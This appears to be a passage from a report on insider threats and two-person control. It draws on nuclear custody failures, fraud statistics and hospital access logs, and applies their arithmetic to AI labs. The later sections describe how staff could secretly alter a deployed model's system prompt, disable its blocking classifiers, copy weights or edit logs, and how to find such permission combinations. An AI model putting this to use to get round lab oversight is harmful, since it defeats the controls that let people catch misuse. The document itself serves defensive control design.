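The U.S. Air Force says that removal is neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline. This is sensible because the programme depends heavily on people admitting to a drinking problem or a bad month before anyone else notices. But the policy probably works less well than its wording suggests, because someone who loses the work they trained for, and has to explain why to their colleagues, may still feel punished.

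### How the layers differ

Suppose a technician passed over for promotion decides to set off a bomb. A supervisor may already have noticed the technician's anger and had them suspended. Watching staff for warning signs lowers the chance that a dangerous person is in the room, but it relies on predicting someone's character, and people change or hide things.

If the forecast is wrong, the technician is still being watched by a colleague who knows what the job should look like. This limits what the technician can do, whatever the technician's character, provided the colleague is honest, alert and brave enough to intervene.

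The lock works even when the whole team is corrupt, because the code is kept elsewhere. But it protects only against the act that needs the code. The team could still try to steal the bomb, damage it or scatter radioactive material.

A strong layer therefore doesn't make up for a weak one. Better vetting won't stop an honest technician from misreading a label, and a lock on a weapon won't stop someone from stealing it. The total protection from all the layers is also hard to estimate. Engineers can calculate the risk from faulty parts, and the Department of Defense requires that the chance of component failures setting off a warhead in normal storage be no more than one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. Nobody can make a comparable calculation of the chance that a technician will turn hostile.

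### Walker: a custodian alone with the keys

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. The most valuable were key lists, the daily settings for the Navy's cipher machines. The encryption was strong, but anyone with a working machine and the right settings could read the messages. In January 1968, North Korea captured a US spy ship with cipher equipment on board. Walker was at times the official custodian of the key lists. He could photograph them when no one else was present and put them back, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

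Before Walker left the Navy in 1976, he recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman who kept supplying keys afterward. Walker later recruited his own brother and son. Walker and Whitworth both had top-secret clearances. No Navy control caught Walker in about 17 years of spying, and the FBI arrested him in May 1985 because his former wife had reported him.

After the arrests, a Defense Department commission under the retired general Richard Stilwell examined the department's security. In November 1985, it reported that too many people had clearances and that the government was too slow to reinvestigate them. The military also adopted two-person integrity, a rule that nobody may handle or have access to top-secret cipher keys alone. This rule would have made it much harder for Walker to take his photographs. It might not have stopped the ring altogether, since Walker was good at recruiting,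 and two recruits with access to the same safe could have photographed the key lists together.

The vetting failure and the custody failure needed different remedies. More frequent investigations might have revealed that Walker was spending more than he earned, but only if an investigator examined his finances closely. A second person at the safe would have hindered him every time, even if every investigator trusted him.

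### Minot: several checks and no checking

On 29 August 2007, Air Force crews at Minot in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber that was to take them to Barksdale in Louisiana for retirement. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but the six on one wing carried nuclear ones.

The Air Force investigated, and so did a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, under the retired general Larry Welch. They found that staff had missed the mistake at one stage after another:

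1. The crew that took the missiles out of storage didn't properly check what each one carried.
2. The crew that towed them to the aircraft didn't check either.
3. The control centre that tracked the weapons failed to compare the missiles' identity with its records.
4. The member of the bomber's crew responsible for inspecting the load looked only at the wing with the harmless missiles.

The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew across the country the next morning, and stood for about nine more hours at Barksdale before a crew there noticed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that six nuclear weapons were missing. Nobody had armed them, so other protections against an explosion remained.

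Minot had enough people to do second checks, and there was no sign of malice. Each crew seems to have assumed that an earlier one had done the check. Staff had also replaced the formal schedule with an informal one that didn't show which missiles were ready to move, and they stored nuclear and non-nuclear missiles in the same area. The task force traced the problem to more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear work, as experienced people left and senior officers concentrated on conventional wars.

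These causes affected every crew at once, so a fifth check of the same kind might have achieved little. A check at Minot would have been more useful if the person doing it had to provide information they could only get by looking, such as a serial number read from the warhead itself. The numbered seals at missile launch centres work a bit like this, because someone off the site has to hear the number.

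### The anthrax letters: a trusted scientist under suspicion

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI and the Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

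Ivins was in charge of a flask of spores that the FBI identified as the parent material of the anthrax in the letters. He also kept the log of what people took from it, so one person controlled both the material and its records. Checking the flask's contents would have revealed little anyway, because a scientist can grow a large quantity of anthrax from a tiny sample. Access records showed that he worked alone in the laboratory late at night for unusually long periods before each set of letters went out. He also helped the FBI as an expert early in the investigation.

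The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the FBI's scientific evidence at the bureau's request and reported in 2011 that this evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. Genetic similarities were consistent with the flask as the source but didn't prove it, and the council thought the FBI had not fully explored other explanations for them. The Justice Department replied that its case also rested on Ivins's late nights, behaviour and statements to investigators. More than a hundred other people had had access to material from the flask, and investigators say they ruled them out one at a time.

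A separate panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, led by Gregory Saathoff, reviewed Ivins's sealed medical records and found that his history, which included stalking and telling therapists about plans to harm people, should have disqualified him from his clearance. The panel accepted the FBI's view of the case and knew he had been accused of murder, so hindsight may have made some signs seem clearer. But the weakness it described would matter even if somebody else sent the letters. His employers either didn't have the warnings or didn't act on them, and the laboratory let him work alone at night with material that could kill people.

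### The exemption at the top

The two-person rule doesn't apply to the president. The Department of Defense calls the president the "sole authority" for using US nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but doesn't have to, and the defense secretary has no veto. The president proves their identity to a military command centre by reading from a card of codes, and the centre sends an order to the crews. Two officers in a missile launch centre must then act together, but they check only whether the order is genuine.

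This exemption is part of the threat model. The Department of Defense defines deliberate unauthorised use to include a nuclear detonation that the president hasn't authorised, so a president can't commit the offence that the system exists to prevent. The locks, zones and paired technicians all protect the president's control of the weapons, and none of them stops a president from misusing it.

The case for this arrangement is serious and rests largely on speed. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take less than half that. After officers have detected the launch and briefed the president, the president may have only minutes to decide. If the order needed a second person, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing that person or cutting off their communications, which would make an attack more tempting.

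The other argument is about civilian command. After 1945, President Truman wanted to keep the decision to use the atomic bomb away from generals who might treat it as an ordinary weapon. Voters elect the president, but not the defense secretary or the officers who might otherwise hold a veto.

The argument against letting a president order a nuclear launch alone is the same as the argument for two-person control in general. A president can be mistaken, ill, drunk or malicious, and one bad order would do more harm than a technician could. In August 1974, in Richard Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. If the story is true, a senior official thought the risk was real enough to improvise a second-person rule with no clear legal basis.

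Officers' duty to refuse an illegal order, which supporters of sole authority sometimes cite, is a weak safeguard. The officers who launch missiles train to act within minutes and know little about why the order came. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order, but when asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know.

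The argument from speed is much stronger for retaliation than for starting a nuclear war. A president who is considering a first strike usually has hours or days, enough time to find a second person. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a law that would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts suggested in 2018 that, except during a surprise attack, the defense secretary should certify that an order is valid and the attorney general should certify that it's legal.

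Both proposals have difficulties. A president might claim that an enemy was about to attack, and others would struggle to disprove that in time. The president also appoints the defense secretary and the attorney general and can dismiss them, so they might be no freer to refuse than the engineers at FTX were. Congress is more independent, but it's slow and can't easily debate a secret strike. Still, even a second person whom the president can dismiss would at least cause a delay and make somebody else answerable for the order, which seems worth having for a first strike.

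### Whether more guards make a site safer

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts told Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Engineers often add a backup in case a part fails, which helps because the part works the same way whether or not it has a backup. People can act differently when they know others are there, and Sagan gives three ways in which extra guards can backfire.

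Each new guard is another person who might help the attackers, and one armed traitor who knows the defences can defeat the loyal guards too, so all the guards may fail from a shared cause. Guards may also shirk, since someone who knows that four colleagues are watching the fence has less reason to watch it carefully. Managers who believe the site is safe may become overconfident and take risks they would have avoided with fewer guards, such as keeping more dangerous material there.

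Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects exist but questioned how strong they are. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. With two guards, each has a 60 per cent chance. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so together they succeed 84 per cent of the time. With six guards, each guard's chance is zero.

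Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a proportion of what remained. The table gives the results for his two versions of this assumption and for Sagan's assumption.

| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard takes off 15 per cent of what remains | Each extra guard takes off 5 per cent of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
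| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions. Whether a third or later guard helps depends on the assumption, so shirking of this kind is a better argument against long chains of approvers than against two-person control. The Department of Defense similarly requires at least two people for an operation but tells units to use no more than the work needs. However, the figures don't account for shared causes of failure, which mattered more at Minot than the number of people.

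Bunn also pointed out that extra guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at US nuclear power plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned. They might fight if there were more of them. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, but one among twenty is probably not. A very small team may also be unable to follow a two-person rule. But Bunn also added dangers that Sagan had not mentioned. A site that expands in a hurry may overwork its guards, rush their background checks or hold down their pay.

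Neither Sagan nor Bunn had good data on how strong these effects are. Bunn suggested collecting some from mock attacks, in which guards and pretend terrorists fight with harmless weapons. These tests do find weaknesses, but guards who know a test is coming are unlikely to shirk during it. A later computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* supported Sagan on shared causes and shirking, but overconfidence didn't make the simulated system backfire. These results show which of Sagan's arguments hold under the simulation's assumptions, but they are little evidence of how real guards behave.

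### Lessons from insiders who succeeded

Sagan said at a 2017 event, recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that the exchange had made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders. They then collected cases from nuclear sites and elsewhere. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* draws advice from those cases, much of it about assumptions managers should drop.

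*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers never to assume that their staff are too loyal to become a threat. People's beliefs, debts and allegiances change, and managers tend to trust the employees they like, which psychologists call the halo effect. Guards need as much scrutiny as other staff. In one database, they committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. In 1984, after the army attacked the holiest Sikh temple, security officials moved Sikh guards away from India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. She had them brought back, and two of them, one reportedly a favourite of hers, shot her that October. Having two guards did not protect her because they were working together.

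Bunn and Sagan also tell managers not to rely on background checks, expect colleagues to report warning signs, or assume that staff follow the rules. The cases of Walker, Ivins and Minot show why. Colleagues often explain away a friend's odd behaviour, or think reporting it is someone else's job. Managers can partly deal with this by making concerns easy to report and by responding to reports with offers of help as well as investigation. They can deal with ignored rules by watching what people do on an ordinary night shift, when no inspector is due.

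This advice comes from cases that went badly wrong, so it is better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail. CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security* reports Sagan's finding that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. That is a strong reason to worry about insiders, but it doesn't show how likely any particular insider is to steal, because it leaves out the many thousands who had the same access without stealing anything.

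## How often exemptions lead to failure

To judge how risky an exemption is, someone has to count the exemptions that caused no trouble as well as those that ended in theft or disaster. Investigators rarely count the harmless ones, because an engineer's proper use of an emergency password doesn't lead to an inquiry.

### What a failure rate needs

Estimating a failure rate requires four numbers: how many exemptions exist, how often people use them, how many failures reviewers have found, and how likely reviewers are to find a failure. Suppose a bank gives 50 engineers an emergency password, each engineer uses it 20 times a year, and reviewers find two cases of misuse that year. That is 0.2 per cent of the 1,000 uses. If reviewers notice only half of all misuse, the estimate doubles to 0.4 per cent, or about four misuses a year.

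The chance of finding a failure is usually the hardest number to estimate, and exemptions tend to lower that chance because someone allowed to bypass a control can often avoid the record it would have made. An organisation that knows of no failures may have honest staff or poor reviewers.

Most published figures give the share of known failures that involved an exemption, not the failure rate. That share can stay the same while the failure rate changes greatly. This table compares two invented companies, each with 1,000 staff and ten failures in a year.

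| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with an exemption | 20 | 400 |
| Staff without one | 980 | 600 |
| Failures by exempt staff | 2 | 2 |
| Failures by other staff | 8 | 8 |
| Share of failures that involved an exemption | 20% | 20% |
| Failure rate among exempt staff | 10% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate among other staff | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Exemptions play a part in 20 per cent of failures at both company A and company B. An exempt employee is about 12 times as likely as a colleague to cause a failure at company A, but less than half as likely at company B. The 20 per cent figure alone therefore doesn't show whether exempt employees are more likely than their colleagues to cause failures.

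### Shares of known failures

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, runs what it believes to be the largest study of fraud by employees. *Occupational Fraud 2026* is based on an online survey that asked certified examiners about the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them.

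Examiners named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 per cent of cases, second only to a lack of controls (33 per cent) and just ahead of a lack of management review (18 per cent). The figure for override was also 19 per cent in ACFE's *2024 Report to the Nations* (2024), so it seems fairly stable.

Like the 20 per cent in the table, this figure is a share of failures. ACFE didn't count harmless overrides, such as a manager skipping a step to pay an honest supplier on time, so you can't tell from its data how often an override leads to fraud. The figure is still useful for deciding what to fix. In about a fifth of these cases the company already had a control and someone overrode it, so adding another control that the same person could override might not have helped.

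ACFE also seems to use the word "override" loosely. The share is 19 or 20 per cent whether the culprit was a junior employee, a manager, or an owner or executive. Junior employees have little authority to override anything, so some examiners probably counted any bypass of an existing control as an override.

Seniority makes a much bigger difference to the size of the loss:

| Culprit | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before discovery |
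|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

These losses suggest that exemptions for senior people deserve the closest attention, because their frauds tend to cost more and last longer. The table doesn't show that an executive is more likely to commit fraud than a clerk, though. Executives probably make up far less than 16 per cent of the workforce, which would suggest that they are more likely to. But ACFE asked each examiner for their largest case, and executives commit the largest frauds, so the survey probably overrepresents them.

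Two-party control depends on people not conspiring, but two or more culprits took part in 49 per cent of the cases in ACFE's data. The median loss was $55,000 with one culprit, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. Many accomplices were outsiders, however. When examiners said who else had taken part, 48 per cent of their answers were other employees and 29 per cent were suppliers. A bribed supplier can send a false invoice but can't approve it, so the 49 per cent figure overstates how often a second approver inside the company would have conspired.

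A feature can be common among failures and still rarely be followed by one. For example, ACFE also found that in 84 per cent of cases, the culprit had shown at least one warning sign from a list of 20, such as living beyond their means, money troubles or a divorce. Staff who show these signs aren't necessarily likely to be thieves, because plenty of honest people have money troubles too, and ACFE didn't survey them. Suppose that 10 people in a company of 10,000 are committing fraud and that 30 per cent of the honest staff show at least one sign. Then about 8 fraudsters and 3,000 honest people show a sign, so only about one in 360 of the people who show one is guilty.

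The evidence above covers only detected frauds. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, nearly three times as many as any other method, and the typical fraud had gone on for a year before it was found. ACFE's members estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud. That figure would include undiscovered cases, but it is their opinion rather than a measurement.

Undiscovered cases leave an even larger gap in the data on nuclear theft. Sagan's finding that insiders were involved in every theft covers only the thefts whose circumstances are known. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were behind the other known thefts too, because the thieves took bulk material, such as powders or liquids, without anyone noticing it was missing. The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*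 traces nearly all known seizures of stolen weapons-usable material to plants that process it in bulk form. Workers there can remove a little at a time without leaving an obvious shortage.

The inference is reasonable, but it means that most of these thefts were discovered when somebody recovered the material, not when the plant noticed it was gone. Thieves whose material was never recovered wouldn't be counted. Insiders were involved in close to 100 per cent of the known thefts, which is good evidence that sites should search staff leaving the site as well as strangers entering it. But that percentage doesn't measure how often insiders steal, since it would be the same whether one in a thousand did or one in a million.

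### Rates of weakness and removal

Some data sets do have a proper denominator, but they don't measure harm. US public companies have to disclose any material weakness, a flaw in their financial controls serious enough that a major error in the accounts could easily go uncorrected. The accounting firm KPMG reviews these disclosures every year. Its *Trends in material weaknesses* (2024) covered 3,502 annual reports, of which 279, or 8 per cent, disclosed at least one material weakness. Of those 279, 43 per cent cited a lack of separation of duties or poor design of controls, up from 39 per cent the year before.

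About 120 companies, or 3.4 per cent of all those that filed a report, disclosed a weakness in the category KPMG uses for separation of duties. This rate is rough because the category also includes badly designed controls of other kinds. In KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026), 238 of 3,307 reports disclosed a weakness. Separation of duties was again among the five main themes, each of which applied to at least a fifth of those 238 companies, but KPMG gave no exact figure. KPMG also raised its count for the previous year from 279 companies to 311, so small changes from year to year probably mean little.

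The 3.4 per cent is the proportion of companies that reported giving one person too much control. Nobody knows how many of those people took advantage of it, and a company can have a material weakness without losing any money.

These disclosures also allow a comparison between companies with and without an exemption, though the two groups differ in size as well. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an outside auditor to test a company's controls, but exempts smaller companies, whose managers assess the controls themselves. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a review of 20 years of filings, found that 37.3 per cent of companies in the smallest class of filers reported ineffective controls in fiscal 2025, compared with 3.8 per cent in the largest class.

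The exemption is probably not the only cause of this tenfold gap, because the small companies that receive it also have fewer accountants to share the work. Ideagen found that 83.6 per cent of managers' adverse reports in 2025 mentioned a shortage of accounting staff or training. Moss Adams' *Trends in Public Company Material Weaknesses* (2025) lists too few qualified accountants and poor separation of duties among the common causes. The true gap may also be wider, since managers who assess their own controls may miss weaknesses that an auditor would find.

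Comparing companies' control failures before and after they outgrow the exemption would be much better evidence of its effect than the raw gap between large and small companies. GAO has made this comparison for cost, and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company lost its exempt status.

Weaknesses also tend to last. Ideagen found that 76 per cent of managers' adverse reports in 2025 came from companies that had already reported ineffective controls. A yearly failure rate therefore shouldn't be read as every company's chance of failing that year, since some companies fail repeatedly and most rarely do.

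Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected the Defense Department's yearly totals for the US military's personnel reliability programme from 1975 to 1990. The share of people permanently removed each year ranged from 2.6 per cent in 1986 to 5.0 per cent in 1978. In 1990 it was 2.9 per cent, or 1,900 of 66,510 people. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) likewise put recent removals at under 4 per cent a year.

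A removal means that officials noticed a problem and dealt with it, so it isn't a failure in the sense that matters most. The removal rate can rise because more staff are unreliable or because supervisors are looking harder. Abrams found no evidence that the fall in the 1980s meant monitoring had become lax, and attributed most of it to drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy that began in 1981. Drug abuse was the most common reason for removal over the whole period, at 30 per cent.

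But drug tests don't detect every drug. Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, pointed out that the military had no cheap way to screen large numbers of people for LSD, and that LSD use may have risen as the campaign against other drugs succeeded. A Defense Department official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems from peers' reports. Between January 1989 and January 1990, three certified servicemen at one submarine base killed themselves or other people, and according to Abrams, recent reviews had found nothing wrong with them.

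The 1990 figure counts the 1,900 people who left the programme over a whole year. It doesn't support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, because the number present on a given day depends on how long each person stayed after becoming unreliable. If supervisors took six months on average to notice, about 950 of the 1,900 would have been at work at once. The total would also include the people whom supervisors never noticed, and nobody knows how many there were.

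The programme still exists, and its governing manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), was last changed in May 2022. But there don't seem to be any public totals for removals after 1990, and the rate may be quite different now that the force has different drug habits and far fewer weapons.

### Emergency access that becomes routine

Hospitals can count how often staff use an exemption but not how often they misuse it, which is the opposite of the problem fraud investigators have. Patient record software usually lets staff see only the records their role requires. Because patients move between wards and doctors cover for one another, many systems also let users override the restriction if they give a reason, and log each override for later review.

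Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions to its access controls. They found that staff used the exceptions too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptional. In later years, staff at Norwegian hospitals were still using emergency access in their everyday work, and checking even a few per cent of the log entries was a very large job.

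If 5,000 staff at a hypothetical hospital each used emergency access twice a week, they would produce 10,000 log entries a week. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each entry would get through 480 in a 40-hour week, so the hospital would need about 21 full-time reviewers. If instead 100 staff each used it once a month, one reviewer could read every entry in about two hours a week.

Hospital logs of emergency access are good evidence of how an exemption spreads. Reviewers can't calculate a failure rate from the logs alone, because the entry for a nurse who read a neighbour's file out of curiosity looks much like the entry for one who was helping on another ward. They would have to investigate a random sample to decide which uses were proper. Even without that investigation, if staff use emergency access every week, their normal permissions are probably too narrow. Widening them a little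 would leave reviewers fewer entries to check.

### The chance of at least one failure

Although nobody has a good failure rate for exemptions, it's possible to work out what a given rate would mean. Suppose a lab has 40 exemptions and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to a serious failure in a year. The chance that a particular exemption causes no failure is 0.995. If the exemptions are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.995 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 82 per cent. The chance of at least one failure is the rest:

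1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%

Over five years, with the same 40 exemptions, the chance of a serious failure rises to about 63 per cent. Even so, each exemption could look reasonable to the person who approved it, because its own risk is only 0.5 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.5 per cent chance of failure per exemption. At 0.05 per cent, the yearly chance of at least one failure would be about 2 per cent, and at 5 per cent it would be about 87 per cent. The data from finance, hospitals and the military are not good enough to show which rate applies to an AI lab. The number of exemptions is easier to know and to change. At the assumed rate, halving it from 40 to 20 would reduce the yearly chance from 18 per cent to about 10 per cent.

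The estimate also assumes that exemptions fail independently. If all 40 depend on the same faulty software, the chance of any failure in a given year may be lower, but a failure may affect all 40 at once.

### Two approvers who miss the same request

Independence matters even more for two-party control. Suppose each of two approvers misses a bad request 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the second approver cuts the risk by nine-tenths.

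In practice, approvers often miss things for the same reason. They may both rely on the same misleading summary, have had the same poor training, or trust the same popular colleague. Engineers who study backup systems have a simple way to allow for this. Call the chance that one approver misses a bad request q, and call the share of those misses that come from a shared cause β (the Greek letter beta). The shared cause makes both approvers miss the request, and this happens with probability βq. Each approver also misses some requests for reasons of their own, with probability (1 − β)q, and both do so at once with probability ((1 − β)q)². Adding the two gives the chance that a bad request gets through:

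βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 10 per cent and β at 30 per cent, the share of bad requests that get past both approvers is 0.03 + 0.07², or about 3.5 per cent. The second approver still helps a lot, but about three and a half times as many bad requests get through as multiplying q by q would suggest. With a third approver who shares the same cause, the share becomes 0.03 + 0.07³.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two approvers both miss | Three approvers all miss |
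|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

When 30 per cent of misses have a common cause, adding a third approver of the same kind reduces the risk only from 3.5 to 3.0 per cent. Keeping two approvers but cutting that share to 10 per cent reduces the risk to 1.8 per cent. A lab could try to cut the share by choosing the second approver from another team and having them check the system itself instead of the requester's description. The share must have been high at Minot, where several crews failed to notice nuclear warheads on a bomber.

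One limitation of the formula is that it treats q as fixed. Dumas argues that groups can sometimes be less reliable than individuals, for instance because subordinates withhold bad news from their superiors. Approvers may also relax when they know that someone else will check. If having a partner makes each approver miss 20 per cent of bad requests instead of 10, and β stays at 30 per cent, then 8 per cent get through, which is only slightly better than the 10 per cent that one careful person would miss. If each approver misses more than about 24 per cent, the pair does worse than that person.

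The 10 and 30 per cent are also only illustrations, and they fit mistakes better than attacks, because an attacker can look for a common cause and exploit it. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the robbers kidnapped both managers' families. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part, but a court acquitted him. Against robbers willing to kidnap both families, β is close to 100 per cent, and requiring a second manager adds little protection.

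### What a clean record is worth

A lab that reviews a random sample of exemption uses and finds no misuse can estimate an upper limit on the true rate of misuse. If that rate is p, the chance that all n uses in the sample are proper is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small p, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

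If reviewers check 100 uses and find nothing wrong, the rate of misuse could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 300 clean checks the limit is 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were above the limit, a sample this clean would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is only an upper bound, and the true rate may well be zero.

Under this rule, a year without failures is weak evidence that exemptions are safe in a small programme. Suppose a lab watches its 40 exemptions for a year and none leads to a failure. If each exemption counts as one check, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent a year, which is 15 times the 0.5 per cent assumed earlier. To lower the limit to 0.5 per cent, the lab would need 600 checks without a failure, which would take 15 years with 40 exemptions.

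Even this much depends on two conditions. The first is that reviewers choose the uses at random, because checks made for a particular reason can give very different results. At US nuclear power plants in 1996, 0.32 per cent of 62,307 random drug and alcohol tests were positive, compared with 16 per cent of 848 tests that followed some cause for suspicion. A reviewer who looks only at suspicious cases will overestimate the rate of misuse, and one who looks only at the uses that engineers volunteer will probably underestimate it.

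Reviewers must also be able to recognise misuse. If they notice only half of it, the limit doubles to 6/n. A lab can measure the share they notice by planting fake misuse among the entries and counting how much of it they catch. If the person under review can edit the log, checking more entries may not help.

### What carries over to AI labs

The arithmetic applies directly to labs because it doesn't depend on what an exemption protects, but the percentages from other fields don't apply directly. For example, the 2.9 per cent of people removed from nuclear duty in 1990 isn't an estimate of the share of engineers who might steal model weights, because many of those people had taken drugs or got into trouble with the law. Similarly, ACFE's 19 per cent isn't an estimate of the chance that a lab manager will abuse an override.

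Some of these patterns probably carry over to AI labs. Senior people cause larger losses because they have access to more and fewer colleagues question them, and both are likely to be true of a lab's senior engineers. Small teams struggle to separate duties in any industry. People start using emergency access routinely when their normal permissions get in the way of their work, and there's no obvious reason why engineers would do this less than nurses.

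Labs may find it harder than banks to discover their failures. A stolen payment leaves an account short, so a customer or an auditor may eventually notice. Copying weights is more like stealing powders or liquids from a nuclear plant, where the first sign of a theft may be the material turning up somewhere else.

Nobody outside the labs can yet calculate a failure rate for any of their exemptions, because no lab has published all the figures needed: how many staff can access its weights alone, how many waivers are in force, how often people use them, how many failures have been found, and how likely its reviewers were to catch one. Contractors had 133 million chats with Anthropic's models while the classifiers were off, but that is a count of uses for only one exemption.

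Public incidents can't be used to estimate how often exemptions lead to failure, because the public usually learns of them when a lab discloses one or a journalist finds out. A lab that searches hard and reports what it finds will seem to have more failures than one that does neither. Labs could avoid this by publishing, for each kind of exemption and without naming anyone, the number of random checks they made, the number of failures, and the results of any tests that used planted cases. A lab that feared these totals would help an attacker could show them to an outside auditor instead.

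## Dividing the power to change a deployed model

A lab can work out who is able to change a live model alone, even if it can't say how often its exemptions fail. Staff can change the model's behavior without altering its weights, by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's messages) or adjusting the settings of its blocking classifiers.

### Finding dangerous combinations

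A lab can look for dangerous combinations of permissions in four steps:

1. List the harmful outcomes, such as a secret instruction in the live prompt or a disabled classifier.
2. For each outcome, list the permissions someone would need to cause it, and any others they would need to hide it.
3. Find every person who holds a full set, and if nobody does, the smallest group that holds one between them.
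4. If that group is too small, take a permission away from someone or add an approver.

Most mistakes are likely to come at step 3, because job titles are a poor guide to what people can do. Engineers keep permissions from old jobs, and some people have two roles. The lab should start from what its systems allow, not from the policy, and include indirect routes. Someone who can reset an approver's password, or add their own name to the list of approvers, can in effect approve changes.

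Delaney and colleagues want labs to tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each level of access. Those totals are useful, but they don't show whether the same person holds several permissions. If ten people can edit the prompt, ten can approve a change and ten can release one, there might be thirty different people with access, or only ten who can each do all three alone.

### Never holding two roles, or never using both on one change

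Much of the thinking about separation of duties in computer systems goes back to David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), they argued that the military mainly wanted its computer systems to keep secrets from leaking, whereas businesses cared more about preventing false changes to their data. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a three-day meeting held that October in response to their paper.

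Clark and Wilson proposed that nobody should edit important data directly. Users should change it only by running approved programs, and the system should keep a list of which user may run which program on which data. Someone must then check that the list keeps duties separate. Whoever writes or certifies a program shouldn't be able to run it on live data. At a lab, a prompt writer would submit new text to a release program, which would reject any text that lacked approval. The engineers who maintain the release program wouldn't be able to use it to publish prompts.

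An organisation can separate duties with a static rule or a dynamic one. David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of NIST explained the difference in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), using payments as the example. Under a static rule, anyone who can start a payment may never authorise one. Under a dynamic rule, the same person may do both, but may not authorise a payment they started.

A static rule is easy to audit, because an auditor can check it against a list of who holds which role, but it takes more staff. A team of four prompt writers would have to split into two who write and two who approve, and work would stall when both approvers were away. Under a dynamic rule, all four can write and approve each other's work, but the software has to record who wrote what. In 1990, Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a dynamic rule from real commerce that the mechanisms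 in the US military's security criteria could not enforce by themselves. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules, so a lab needn't treat those rules as the only acceptable design.

A lab needs a rule that stops people from approving their own changes, even in a later login session. Access-control software that offers "dynamic" separation of duties may not do this, so buyers should ask what its makers mean by the term. In the standard model of role-based access that NIST researchers proposed in 2001, a dynamic rule stops someone from having two roles active at the same time. An employee could still write a change, log out, log back in as an approver and approve it.

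The rule for logs must be static, meaning that nobody who can change the model should ever be able to alter the logs. The software enforces a dynamic rule by looking up who wrote the change, so a person who can alter that record can approve their own work.

### A worked example

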